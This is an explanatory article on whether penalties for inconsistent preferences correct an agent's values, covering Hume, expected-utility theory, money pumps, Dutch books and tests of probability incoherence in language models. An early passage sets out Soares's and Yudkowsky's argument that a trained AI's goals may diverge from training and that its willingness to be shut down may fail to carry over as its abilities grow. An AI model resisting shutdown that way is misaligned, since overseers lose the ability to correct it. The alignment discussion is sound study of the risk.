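# Coherence Pressure: Whether Penalties for Inconsistent Preferences Correct an Agent's Values

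## Why the world might correct preferences as well as beliefs

Coherence pressure is any force that penalizes an agent for having inconsistent preferences, and so tends to make the agent, or its successors, more coherent. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how beliefs and desires should fit together and guide choice. AI safety researchers took it up because it bears on whether anything corrects a learning system's desires the way experience corrects its beliefs.

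On the face of it, the world corrects only beliefs. A traveller who thinks the last bus leaves at midnight, when it leaves at eleven, misses it and learns that the belief was wrong. A burglar who knows the timetable catches the bus, and nothing on the journey contradicts the burglar's aim, because an aim doesn't predict anything. An arrest may teach the burglar that burglary is risky, but that is a belief about burglary, and the burglar may still want other people's property.

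David Hume gave the classic argument for this difference in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argued that beliefs are copies of things, and that a belief is false when it disagrees with what it copies. A passion, his word for a desire or an emotion, copies nothing. Being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, is a condition a person is in, so facts cannot contradict it. He concluded that no passion is contrary to reason, not even preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

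Hume allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, he argued, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent stops longing for it when they learn that it does not. Facts can thus change many desires by changing beliefs, but the desires they change are for things wanted as a means to something else. Value correction, by contrast, is a change in what an agent wants for its own sake that makes its goals better by a moral or human standard, beyond making them consistent. Hume's argument gives no reason to expect facts alone to bring that about.

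Anti-Humeans reject Hume's picture, holding that a belief about what would be good can sometimes motivate a person without any desire. David Lewis used decision theory to argue against them that an agent whose desires necessarily followed its beliefs about goodness would become incoherent as it learned. Several philosophers have since proposed versions of anti-Humeanism that escape his argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). If the anti-Humeans are right about some minds, then learning what is good could change what those minds want. That would not show that every mind able to learn works this way.

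Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a similar contrast for machine learning in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Developers train a neural network with a loss function, a formula that gives worse outputs a higher number. They adjust the network's internal parameters in small steps that lower this number, a procedure called gradient descent. If the network forms beliefs in a faulty way, it predicts badly, the loss rises, and the next steps reduce the fault. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Because there is roughly one right description of the environment, corrections from many different tasks all move the network towards the same beliefs. Goals have no such single answer. Yudkowsky wrote of "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively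 coherent fixpoints", meaning that an agent could consistently hold any of many utility functions (rankings of outcomes by number) and still endorse it after examining itself.

Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the slogan and concerns only goals that agree with the loss function on the training cases but differ from it elsewhere. Training does penalise a goal that leads to bad scores, as critics of the slogan point out. But if two goals lead to the same action in every training case, they earn the same score, so the score does not lead gradient descent to favour either one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with human evolution. Natural selection optimised human ancestors very strictly for reproductive fitness. Their descendants' abilities extended to landing on the Moon, but their goals diverged from fitness, as contraception shows.

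Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, described the same idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) as an "attractor well", a low point towards which many different paths lead. Varied training tasks all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as arithmetic underlies every sum about bags of apples. The well has a "free parameter", the system's goal. Soares imagined a laboratory that trains an AI system to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely and to stop resisting shutdown. When the system's abilities suddenly begin to work far outside its training, the correction to its reasoning carries over, because accurate forecasts help with almost any goal, but the willingness to be shut down does not, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal.

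This is a thought experiment supported by a single historical case, human evolution, which Yudkowsky himself calls "our one data point". Other writers dispute that the case transfers to AI. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists several examples, including Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and Beren Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). The logical part of the argument does not depend on the evolutionary example, because a score on outputs cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same outputs. How much this matters in practice depends on which of these goals gradient descent tends to find, which is an empirical question.

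If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI systems from different developers should become similar in their capabilities but could still differ in their goals. Developers could not rely on good values to develop alongside competence and would have to instil them deliberately. This claim is stronger than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. *Orthogonality*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the thesis leaves open how hard any given goal is to instil. The argument about reality hitting back concerns what training will tend to produce.

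### The apparent exception

Preferences, like beliefs, can conflict with each other. An agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. No single preference is at fault. Hume, who considered passions one at a time, saw nothing contrary to reason even in preferring one's own acknowledged lesser good. But the agent with circular preferences has lost money it wanted to keep, and we can see this without appealing to an outside moral standard. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the main source for this argument in AI safety. It opens with the question of why an AI would care which decision theory is popular among academics, and answers that an agent that departs from the theory throws away things it wants.

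Saying exactly which preferences conflict requires four terms. An agent has a preference for one option over another when it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing. An outcome is a way things may turn out, such as a holiday in Cardiff. A lottery is an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent chooses as if it maximised their expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by probability.

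In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which such numbers exist. The modern presentation has four axioms, and "coherent" here means satisfying all of them. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The traveller meets this condition by having a ranking of all three cities. Someone who cannot compare making two more people literate with helping two more people to reach the age of sixty does not meet it.
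- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Since the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff must also beat Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. There must be odds at which the traveller would as soon gamble on Cardiff or Amsterdam as take Bangkok for certain.
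- Independence: a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with a third. The traveller must prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, because the two tosses differ only in what heads brings.

Each of these axioms is open to dispute. Many decision theorists deny that rationality requires Completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgments a person makes but does not require anyone to make them. For economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses, Completeness follows from the definition, since a person who faces two options has to take one of them. Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

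### What the theorem proves

Continuity makes it possible to measure strength of preference. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be assigned (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4. The end points are set by convention, as on a thermometer. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new numbers describe the same preferences. For the same reason, utilities do not show whether one person wants Cardiff more than another person does.

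The theorem generalises from this case. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, outcome O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, define expected utility as

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent's ranking of the lotteries matches their ranking by expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This is a representation theorem, which shows that the axioms and the utility function describe the same agents. The agent need not do any arithmetic or have the concept of utility. As Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* explains for a related version of the theory, rational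 agents merely act "as if" they maximised expected utility.

A famous example from the economist Maurice Allais shows how preferences can fall outside the theorem. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, with the remaining tickets paying nothing in either gamble. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. Let u be the utility of a prize, with u($0) = 0. Taking the certain sum requires u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500). Taking the 33 tickets requires 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400). No utilities satisfy both inequalities, so these people violate Independence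 and no utility function over the money prizes represents their preferences.

We can't tell from the theorem whether an agent that no utility function represents has lost anything. The theorem describes a set of preferences at one moment. It includes no sequence of trades, no exploiter (someone who offers the trades and keeps what the agent loses) and no notion of the agent ending up worse off than it began. To conclude that such an agent will lose things it values, we need a further argument, with further assumptions about which offers the agent meets and what it can foresee.

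The theorem also does not restrict what u may favour. The burglar's preferences can satisfy all four axioms, and so can those of Hume's character who would let the world end rather than have his finger scratched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

### Three separate questions

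Writers on coherence often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether incoherence can leave an agent worse off. The example of circular preferences among fruit suggests that it can, but only if someone offers the swaps, or circumstances have the same effect, and the agent accepts each one.

Another question is whether losses from inconsistency make agents coherent. A weakness can persist as long as nothing exploits it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a research page by Katja Grace, lists conditions that would roughly have to hold before a possible loss led an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a relation among many preferences it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond by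 reforming its preferences, though it might instead conclude that losing the money was fine because each exchange was an improvement. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. An outsider such as the agent's developer could alter them instead, but a developer has its own reasons for wanting the agent's preferences to match the developer's. Grace concluded that some pressure towards coherence exists, but that it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

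The remaining question is whether becoming coherent improves an agent's values. Grace gives the example of a creature that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. If the creature becomes coherent, it will probably come to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. It will then waste less and pursue balls more effectively, but it will still care about balls.

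## How a money pump works

An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and it will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with an apple. An exploiter offers a quince for the apple and $1, then a pear for the quince and $1, then the original apple for the pear and $1. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with the same apple and $3 less. After 100 circuits it has made 300 trades and lost $300. Each trade was an improvement by its own preferences, but it would much rather have the apple and the $300 than the apple alone.

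A series of trades like this is a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) credits the first example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. A candidate for a university job prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, the candidate prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the candidate prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay matters more than the difference in prestige. In Gustafsson's version, a corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes the candidate has the original contract back and has lost $60.

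As the candidate's case suggests, circular preferences can come from seemingly sensible ways of comparing options. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes an agent that compares options in several respects and prefers whichever is better in more of them. Such an agent might rank the fruits, from best to worst, as apple, pear, quince for flavour; pear, quince, apple for keeping well; and quince, apple, pear for cheapness. It would then prefer the apple to the pear for its flavour and price, the pear to the quince for its flavour and keeping, and the quince to the apple for its keeping and price. Its overall preference would be circular even though none of the three rankings is.

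An agent with a utility function can't be money-pumped this way. It accepts a swap only if its utility function assigns a higher number to the result, so each swap it accepts raises that number. It could end up with the same apple and $3 less only if it assigned a higher number to the apple without the $3 than to the apple with it.

### What the simple pump takes for granted

The agent must be willing to give up something it cares about to satisfy each preference. Gustafsson states this as the principle that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. Without the principle, an agent could keep its circular preferences and refuse to give up anything for them. What the agent gives up need not be money, and an agent indifferent to money would lose nothing by giving it away. The preferences must also persist as the losses mount. To complete the hundredth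 circuit, the agent must still prefer an apple to a pear by at least $1 when it is already $299 poorer.

The preferences must also stay the same throughout, and they must concern what the agent ends up holding. *A confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the case of an agent that is content to go round the circle forever and pay for each lap. Such an agent may like that sort of history, in which case it is buying something it wants, and its preferences over whole histories may be consistent.

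The exploiter must keep making offers and always have the right fruit available, and the agent must judge each offer as if no more would follow.

Critics attacked this lack of foresight. Anyone can lose to a trader who knows more, so such a loss does not necessarily show a fault in the loser's preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz both accept the point and require that the agent know in advance every offer it will receive. But an agent that knows this much seems able to protect itself. The philosopher Frederic Schick wrote in 1986 that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" may turn the offer down and stop the pump.

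### An agent that looks ahead

Decision theorists usually model this kind of foresight as backward induction. The agent first works out what it would do at the last choice it could face. It takes that prediction as given when it considers the choice before it, and continues back to the first.

Suppose the exploiter will make at most three offers and will leave as soon as the agent refuses one. By the third offer, the agent would have paid $2 and hold a pear, and it would pay another $1 for the apple. Accepting the pear at the second offer would therefore leave it with the apple and $3 less, while refusing would leave it with the quince and $1 less. It prefers the second outcome, so it would refuse. Knowing this, it can safely accept the first offer and trade its apple for the quince, which it prefers. It then refuses the second offer, and the trading ends.

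If the same agent gets six offers, enough for two circuits, it refuses the first trade. The table starts with the last offer because the reasoning starts there. Each outcome shows what the agent would hold at the end and how much it would have paid in total.

| Offer | Outcome if it accepts | Outcome if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: apple for pear | apple, $6 paid | pear, $5 paid | accept |
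| 5: pear for quince | apple, $6 paid | quince, $4 paid | refuse |
| 4: quince for apple | quince, $4 paid | apple, $3 paid | accept |
| 3: apple for pear | quince, $4 paid | pear, $2 paid | refuse |
| 2: pear for quince | pear, $2 paid | quince, $1 paid | accept |
| 1: quince for apple | pear, $2 paid | apple, nothing paid | refuse |

The agent prefers a quince to its apple, but it can see that it would then trade the quince for a pear, which it likes less than the apple, so it keeps the apple. A foresighted agent makes the first trade only if it prefers what it would end up with to what it already has. Rabinowicz shows that this foresight protects the agent however many options the circle contains and however many circuits the exploiter plans.

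### Pumps built for foresight

This protection depends on the exploiter leaving after a refusal. Rabinowicz had argued that foresight stops the pump, but in 1997 he found that a persistent exploiter can still exploit an agent with foresight by repeating each refused offer at the next stage. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) uses the example of an ice-cream seller. A customer who turns down the first deal has not secured her pint of vanilla, because she may accept the same deal a moment later.

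With three stages, the fruit the agent ends up with depends only on how many times it trades. If it never trades, it keeps the apple. One trade leaves it with a quince, two with a pear, and three with the apple and $3 less. At the last stage it will trade whatever it is holding, because it always prefers the next fruit in the circle. At the second stage it knows this, so it is choosing only whether to end up one fruit further round the circle, which it also prefers. The same reasoning applies at the first stage. The agent therefore accepts all three offers and loses $3, even though it foresaw the whole sequence. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of stages, so an exploiter with 300 offers can take the full $300 from an agent with perfect foresight.

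The weak point in this reasoning is that the agent must assume it would choose rationally at every later stage, including stages it could reach only by first choosing irrationally. But an agent that had just foolishly refused a trade would have some evidence that it makes mistakes, and it might expect to make more. Gustafsson shows that some expectations of this kind lead the agent to refuse the first trade, so the pump fails.

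Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the difficulty with a pump in which the choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading at once. The agent again starts with an apple, and its decision tree has three forks:

- At the first fork, the agent can pay $1 to keep its apple, and the exploiter leaves. If it refuses, it goes on to the second fork.
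- At the second fork, it can swap the apple for a pear at no charge, and the exploiter leaves. If it refuses, it goes on to the third fork.
- At the third fork, it can swap the apple for a quince at no charge. If it refuses, it keeps the apple and has paid nothing.

The agent could keep its apple for free by refusing three times. But it prefers the quince to the apple, so it would take the quince at the third fork. At the second fork, it is therefore choosing between a pear and a quince, and it would take the pear. At the first fork, then, it is choosing between a pear and the apple with $1 less. It prefers the latter, so it pays $1 to keep the apple it already owns.

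This argument works even if the agent would not trust itself after making a mistake. Suppose the agent could reach the third fork without choosing irrationally. It would take the quince there, so refusing the pear at the second fork would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. A rational agent therefore never reaches the third fork. Now suppose it could reach the second fork without choosing irrationally. It would have to take the pear, because refusing is irrational. But the agent prefers the apple with $1 less to the pear, so refusing to pay at the first fork would have been irrational, which is again a contradiction. The only rational choice is therefore to pay at the first fork.

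The payment is arguably sensible, since the agent can't make its later self refuse the quince and $1 is a fair price for avoiding a worse result. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is rational given the preferences, but he thinks the preferences are at fault because they are why the agent can't rely on itself to keep a free apple. He also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000, provided that its preferences stay the same when small sums are added to the options.

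Another objection is that falling for a money pump may not show that an agent's preferences are at fault, because an endless series of offers might also ruin an agent with faultless preferences. Suppose an exploiter offers a little more money at each step, without end, but an agent who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth taking, yet an agent who takes them all loses money. Gustafsson answers that foresight protects a consistent agent. If it predicted that it would accept every later offer, it would refuse the first. It may still miss out on money that it could have had for certain, because any stopping point is arbitrary, but it need not pay for what it could have kept for free.

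### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Circular preferences violate Transitivity. Violations of Independence, which involve preferences about risk, lead to a different kind of pump. For example, an agent might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into both options, so Independence requires an agent that prefers the sure $30 to also prefer the 25% chance of $30.

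Now suppose the choice is part of a game with two draws. The agent has a 25% chance of getting through the first draw, and otherwise the game ends with nothing. If it gets through, it receives either $30 or a second draw with an 80% chance of $45, depending on which plan it holds. It starts with the $30 plan. Before the first draw, that plan amounts to a 25% chance of $30, and the $45 plan amounts to a 20% chance of $45. It prefers the $45 plan and pays $1 to switch. If it gets through the first draw, it prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, so it pays another $1 to switch back and collects its $30. Keeping the $30 plan throughout would have saved it $1 if it lost the first draw and $2 if it got through.

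Yudkowsky described a pump of this kind in *The Allais Paradox* (2008), with larger prizes, dice and a payment of one penny for each switch. A reader commented that someone who knows they will switch back has no reason to pay for the first switch. This is the foresight objection again, and it is correct. Gustafsson presents a version that meets it. The agent starts with the $45 plan, and the exploiter asks for $1 to leave it alone. If the agent refuses and then gets through the first draw, the exploiter will offer to replace its 80% chance of $45 with a sure $30. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay effectively leaves it with a 25% chance of $30. It would rather have a 20% chance of $45 with $1 less, so it pays. However the draws turn out, it ends up $1 worse off than if it had refused both offers.

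The sums come from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Of 77 people offered the first pair, 78% took the sure $30. Of 81 other people offered the second pair, 58% took the 20% chance of $45. If the two groups were alike, at least 36% of people must have both preferences. A third group of 85 faced the game with two draws and had to choose before the first one. The odds were the same as in the second pair, but 74% of this group chose the $30. They seem to have thought only about what they would want if they got through the first draw. People who think this way would never pay for the first switch, so this pump would take nothing from them. They escape it through another inconsistency, since their choice depends on how the odds are described.

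The Allais choices among 100 tickets need a different design, because they do not include a direct preference between the two parts that differ. Gustafsson adapts one from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppose someone prefers the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second, but holds the other option from each pair. A coin toss will decide which of the two options counts. Whichever way the coin falls, they would then pay $2 to exchange that option for the one they prefer. But exchanging in both cases leaves the overall odds unchanged, at a 16.5% chance of $2,500, a 50% chance of $2,400 and a 33.5% chance of nothing. Someone who foresees paying $2 for no change in the odds will pay $1 before the toss to make the exploiter leave, though they could have refused every offer and paid nothing. The design works on both cautious and bold people, because both dislike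 getting the same odds with less money.

The other two axioms, Completeness and Continuity, are harder to defend with money pumps. There is a pump against incomplete preferences, but those preferences only permit the losing trades without requiring them. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has produced a true pump for Continuity. An agent that will not accept any risk of some dreadful outcome would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That may seem excessive, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, so it has no guaranteed loss.

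### Why the past must not count

All the pumps against foresighted agents rest on an assumption Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It holds that whether an option is rational at a given fork depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach, not on earlier forks or the options it turned down there. In the tree with three forks, the agent arrives at the last one having twice refused to give up its apple. If that history gave it a reason to refuse again, it would keep the apple for free and the pump would fail. Separability rules out that reason, so the agent only compares an apple with a quince.

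A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that an agent aware of the scheme could turn down an option it prefers at one step to get a better result at the end. "Memoryless" is a little too strong, because the agent in these pumps may remember everything it has done. Separability implies only that the memory gives it no reason to choose differently now. Gustafsson defends separability by comparing missed opportunities to sunk costs. Once the chance of a free apple has gone, regret cannot bring it back, and an agent that prefers one of the remaining options, all things considered, has no reason to take another. This is also his main reply to the claim that an agent can escape the pump by sticking to a plan.

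The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. Abigail wins the toss. If only the future counted, the mother would now face the same choice as before and should want to toss again, but she reasonably gives Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

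The reply is plausible, but an agent with circular preferences could use it too. If fairness can be part of an outcome, then "an apple with $1 less, when I could have kept it for free" might also be a separate outcome that the agent dislikes. Any series of choices is consistent if the outcomes are described finely enough. To prevent this, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference, and he argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would leave agents free to care about anything. The argument for consistency thus depends on a judgment about what is worth caring about, though a much more modest one than a moral standard would require.

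Rabinowicz accepts that agents with foresight can be exploited but doubts that this makes them irrational. He compares a person at different times to a household with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers a pear to an apple and an apple to a quince, while the husband prefers a quince to a pear. A trader could sell her the pear, sell him the quince and sell her back the apple. The couple would lose money, although neither has circular preferences and each trade was reasonable for the person who made it. Rabinowicz argues that if we don't call either spouse irrational, an agent that makes each choice sensibly but can't control its later choices need not be irrational either. Gustafsson replies to a similar comparison that the members of a group lose because they want different things. The agent in a money pump wants the same things at every choice, so its earlier and later selves should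 be able to coordinate. Gustafsson seems right about the source of the loss, but this does not settle whether a preference formed for good reasons becomes irrational because someone could exploit it.

Gustafsson also assumes that if certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational should not be a matter of luck. The pump therefore only has to be possible, which limits what his argument implies about coherence pressure. He says he does not aim to show that consistent preferences are useful or that circular ones are likely to do harm.

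### "I would notice and stop"

Many people respond to the fruit trader example by saying that they would catch on after a lap or two and walk away, and they probably would. Gustafsson cites work by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig finding that people do not let others pump them continuously. A trader who stops after one lap loses $3 instead of $300.

But to stop, the agent must depart from the preferences that caused the loss. Suppose it is holding the pear when it realizes it is being exploited. The exploiter offers the apple for $1, and the agent, which has always preferred the apple at that price, refuses. If it has changed its preference between the two, its preferences no longer form a cycle and it has become more consistent. Gustafsson therefore remarks that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If it still prefers the apple but refuses anyway,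 it has saved its money by not acting on its preference.

The second case matters for coherence pressure because an agent can limit its losses without becoming consistent. It may learn to distrust one trader, or to refuse any third swap in a row, while keeping all three preferences about fruit. It would then avoid this pump but remain vulnerable to others, such as the one that charges $1 at the start and ends before a second swap.

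## Dutch books and what they correct in beliefs

A traveller who has the wrong time for the last bus has a false belief. Beliefs can also contradict one another, as circular preferences do, and someone can then exploit the believer without knowing any more about the world than the believer does. A Dutch book, the betting counterpart of the money pump, is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together lose the agent money whatever happens. Coherence here means that the agent's probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory, which they can do regardless of what the agent wants.

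The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the argument in passing in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Both tied a degree of belief to a price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely should be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents, its expected value to them. The exploiter decides which tickets to trade, how many of each, and who buys.

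Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give a simple case. An agent assigns probability 0.6 to one event and 0.5 to another, although exactly one of them must happen. An exploiter sells it a ticket on each event for a total of $1.10, where a ticket pays $1 if its event happens. Only one ticket pays, so the agent loses 10 cents. If the agent had assigned 0.6 and 0.3, the exploiter would have bought both tickets from it for 90 cents and collected $1. Either way, the exploiter doesn't need an opinion about which event will happen.

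### The theorem and its converse

De Finetti's theorem covers every violation of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how an exploiter would use each one:

- No probability is negative. An agent that assigns −0.1 to an event would pay the exploiter 10 cents to take a ticket on it, and would owe another $1 if the event happened.
- Whatever must be true has probability 1. An agent that assigns 0.9 to a certainty would sell for 90 cents a ticket that is bound to cost it $1.
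- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. If the agent's figure for "A or B" is below that sum, the exploiter sells it separate tickets on A and B and buys from it a ticket on "A or B". The payouts cancel, and the agent loses the difference in price. If the figure is above the sum, the exploiter reverses all three trades.

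The argument also needs the converse, that if an agent's probabilities obey the axioms, no finite set of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss. Otherwise there would be little point in becoming coherent. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so any finite combination does too. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value, so no such combination exists.

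### Measuring incoherence in language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the theorem to test language models. They showed the models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They measured returns in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, a measure of how much it moves from day to day. In one case the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

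An exploiter could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for about 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for about 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the exploiter receives a third of a unit from one of the purchased tickets and pays the same amount on the sold ticket. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the exploiter keeps about 0.0111.

Andrews and Sarkar's measure, arbitrage profit, is the largest guaranteed gain per unit staked from betting against the stated probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability the model states for event i, and let bᵢ be the exploiter's stake on that event, negative for a bet against it. Divide the possible outcomes as finely as the events distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The exploiter's gain in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. Arbitrage profit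 is then

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner part is the exploiter's gain in its worst outcome, and the exploiter picks stakes to maximise it. Total stakes are capped because otherwise the exploiter could keep doubling the profit indefinitely by doubling every bet. This maximisation is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely and exactly.

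The same number is the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. In the example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lowering that of the wide one by 0.0111 makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would. If some coherent forecast lies within 0.0111 of every stated probability, the exploiter can guarantee at most 0.0111 per unit staked, because nobody can guarantee a profit at the coherent prices and moving each price by at most 0.0111 can add no more than that. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove that the exploiter can always reach this limit.

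They tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025, and collected 365,100 answers. Four ranges of return yield 14 nontrivial events, and they asked the model each question in a separate session, as if from a different user. The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.002067, which is small but about 40 times what rounding could produce. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, which would let an exploiter guarantee almost 20 cents per dollar staked.

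The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between the models' rankings on coherence and accuracy was 0.9143, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But incoherence varied by a factor of nearly 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Some models' training data may also have included the returns, which would have improved both scores because those models could reproduce the outcomes instead of forecasting them.

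Further experiments, run only on GPT-OSS-120B, tested possible causes of the inconsistency. Random variation explained little of it, since 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts. Asking about all 14 events in a single query almost eliminated the inconsistency, so the model could give coherent answers when it was asked about the events together. Naming the company and adding a news headline made the answers less coherent, as did instructing the model to start from the frequencies of past returns.

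Andrews and Sarkar report that irrelevant remarks had the same effect and could raise incoherence tenfold. They added notes in which a supposed user mentioned drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came when the user expressed optimism, or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Even if a gut feeling carried information, it should shift related probabilities consistently. If it pulled every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite would both move towards 70%, though they must add up to 100%.

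Filbry and colleagues found a similar gap between separate and joint questions. They built Dutch books against three models on 30 sets of related questions about politics, economics, technology and society. The tests checked whether the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives added up to 1, whether the models rated a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one inside it, and whether they gave the same event the same probability under different descriptions. When each question came in a separate chat, the models were exploitable in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and test. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. They suggest that models can apply the basic rules of probability but keep no common record of their beliefs between conversations.

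It is then unclear who is inconsistent. Rabinowicz's married couple lost money although neither spouse had circular preferences. A model's conversations could likewise each be coherent but conflict with one another, and a company that honoured every price the model quoted would still lose money.

### Bets placed over time

The bets so far involve an agent that learns nothing between them. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to respond to new information by breaking the usual rule, conditionalization. Under this rule, an agent that learns E must give A the probability it had earlier assigned to A given E, which is its earlier probability for A and E together divided by its earlier probability for E.

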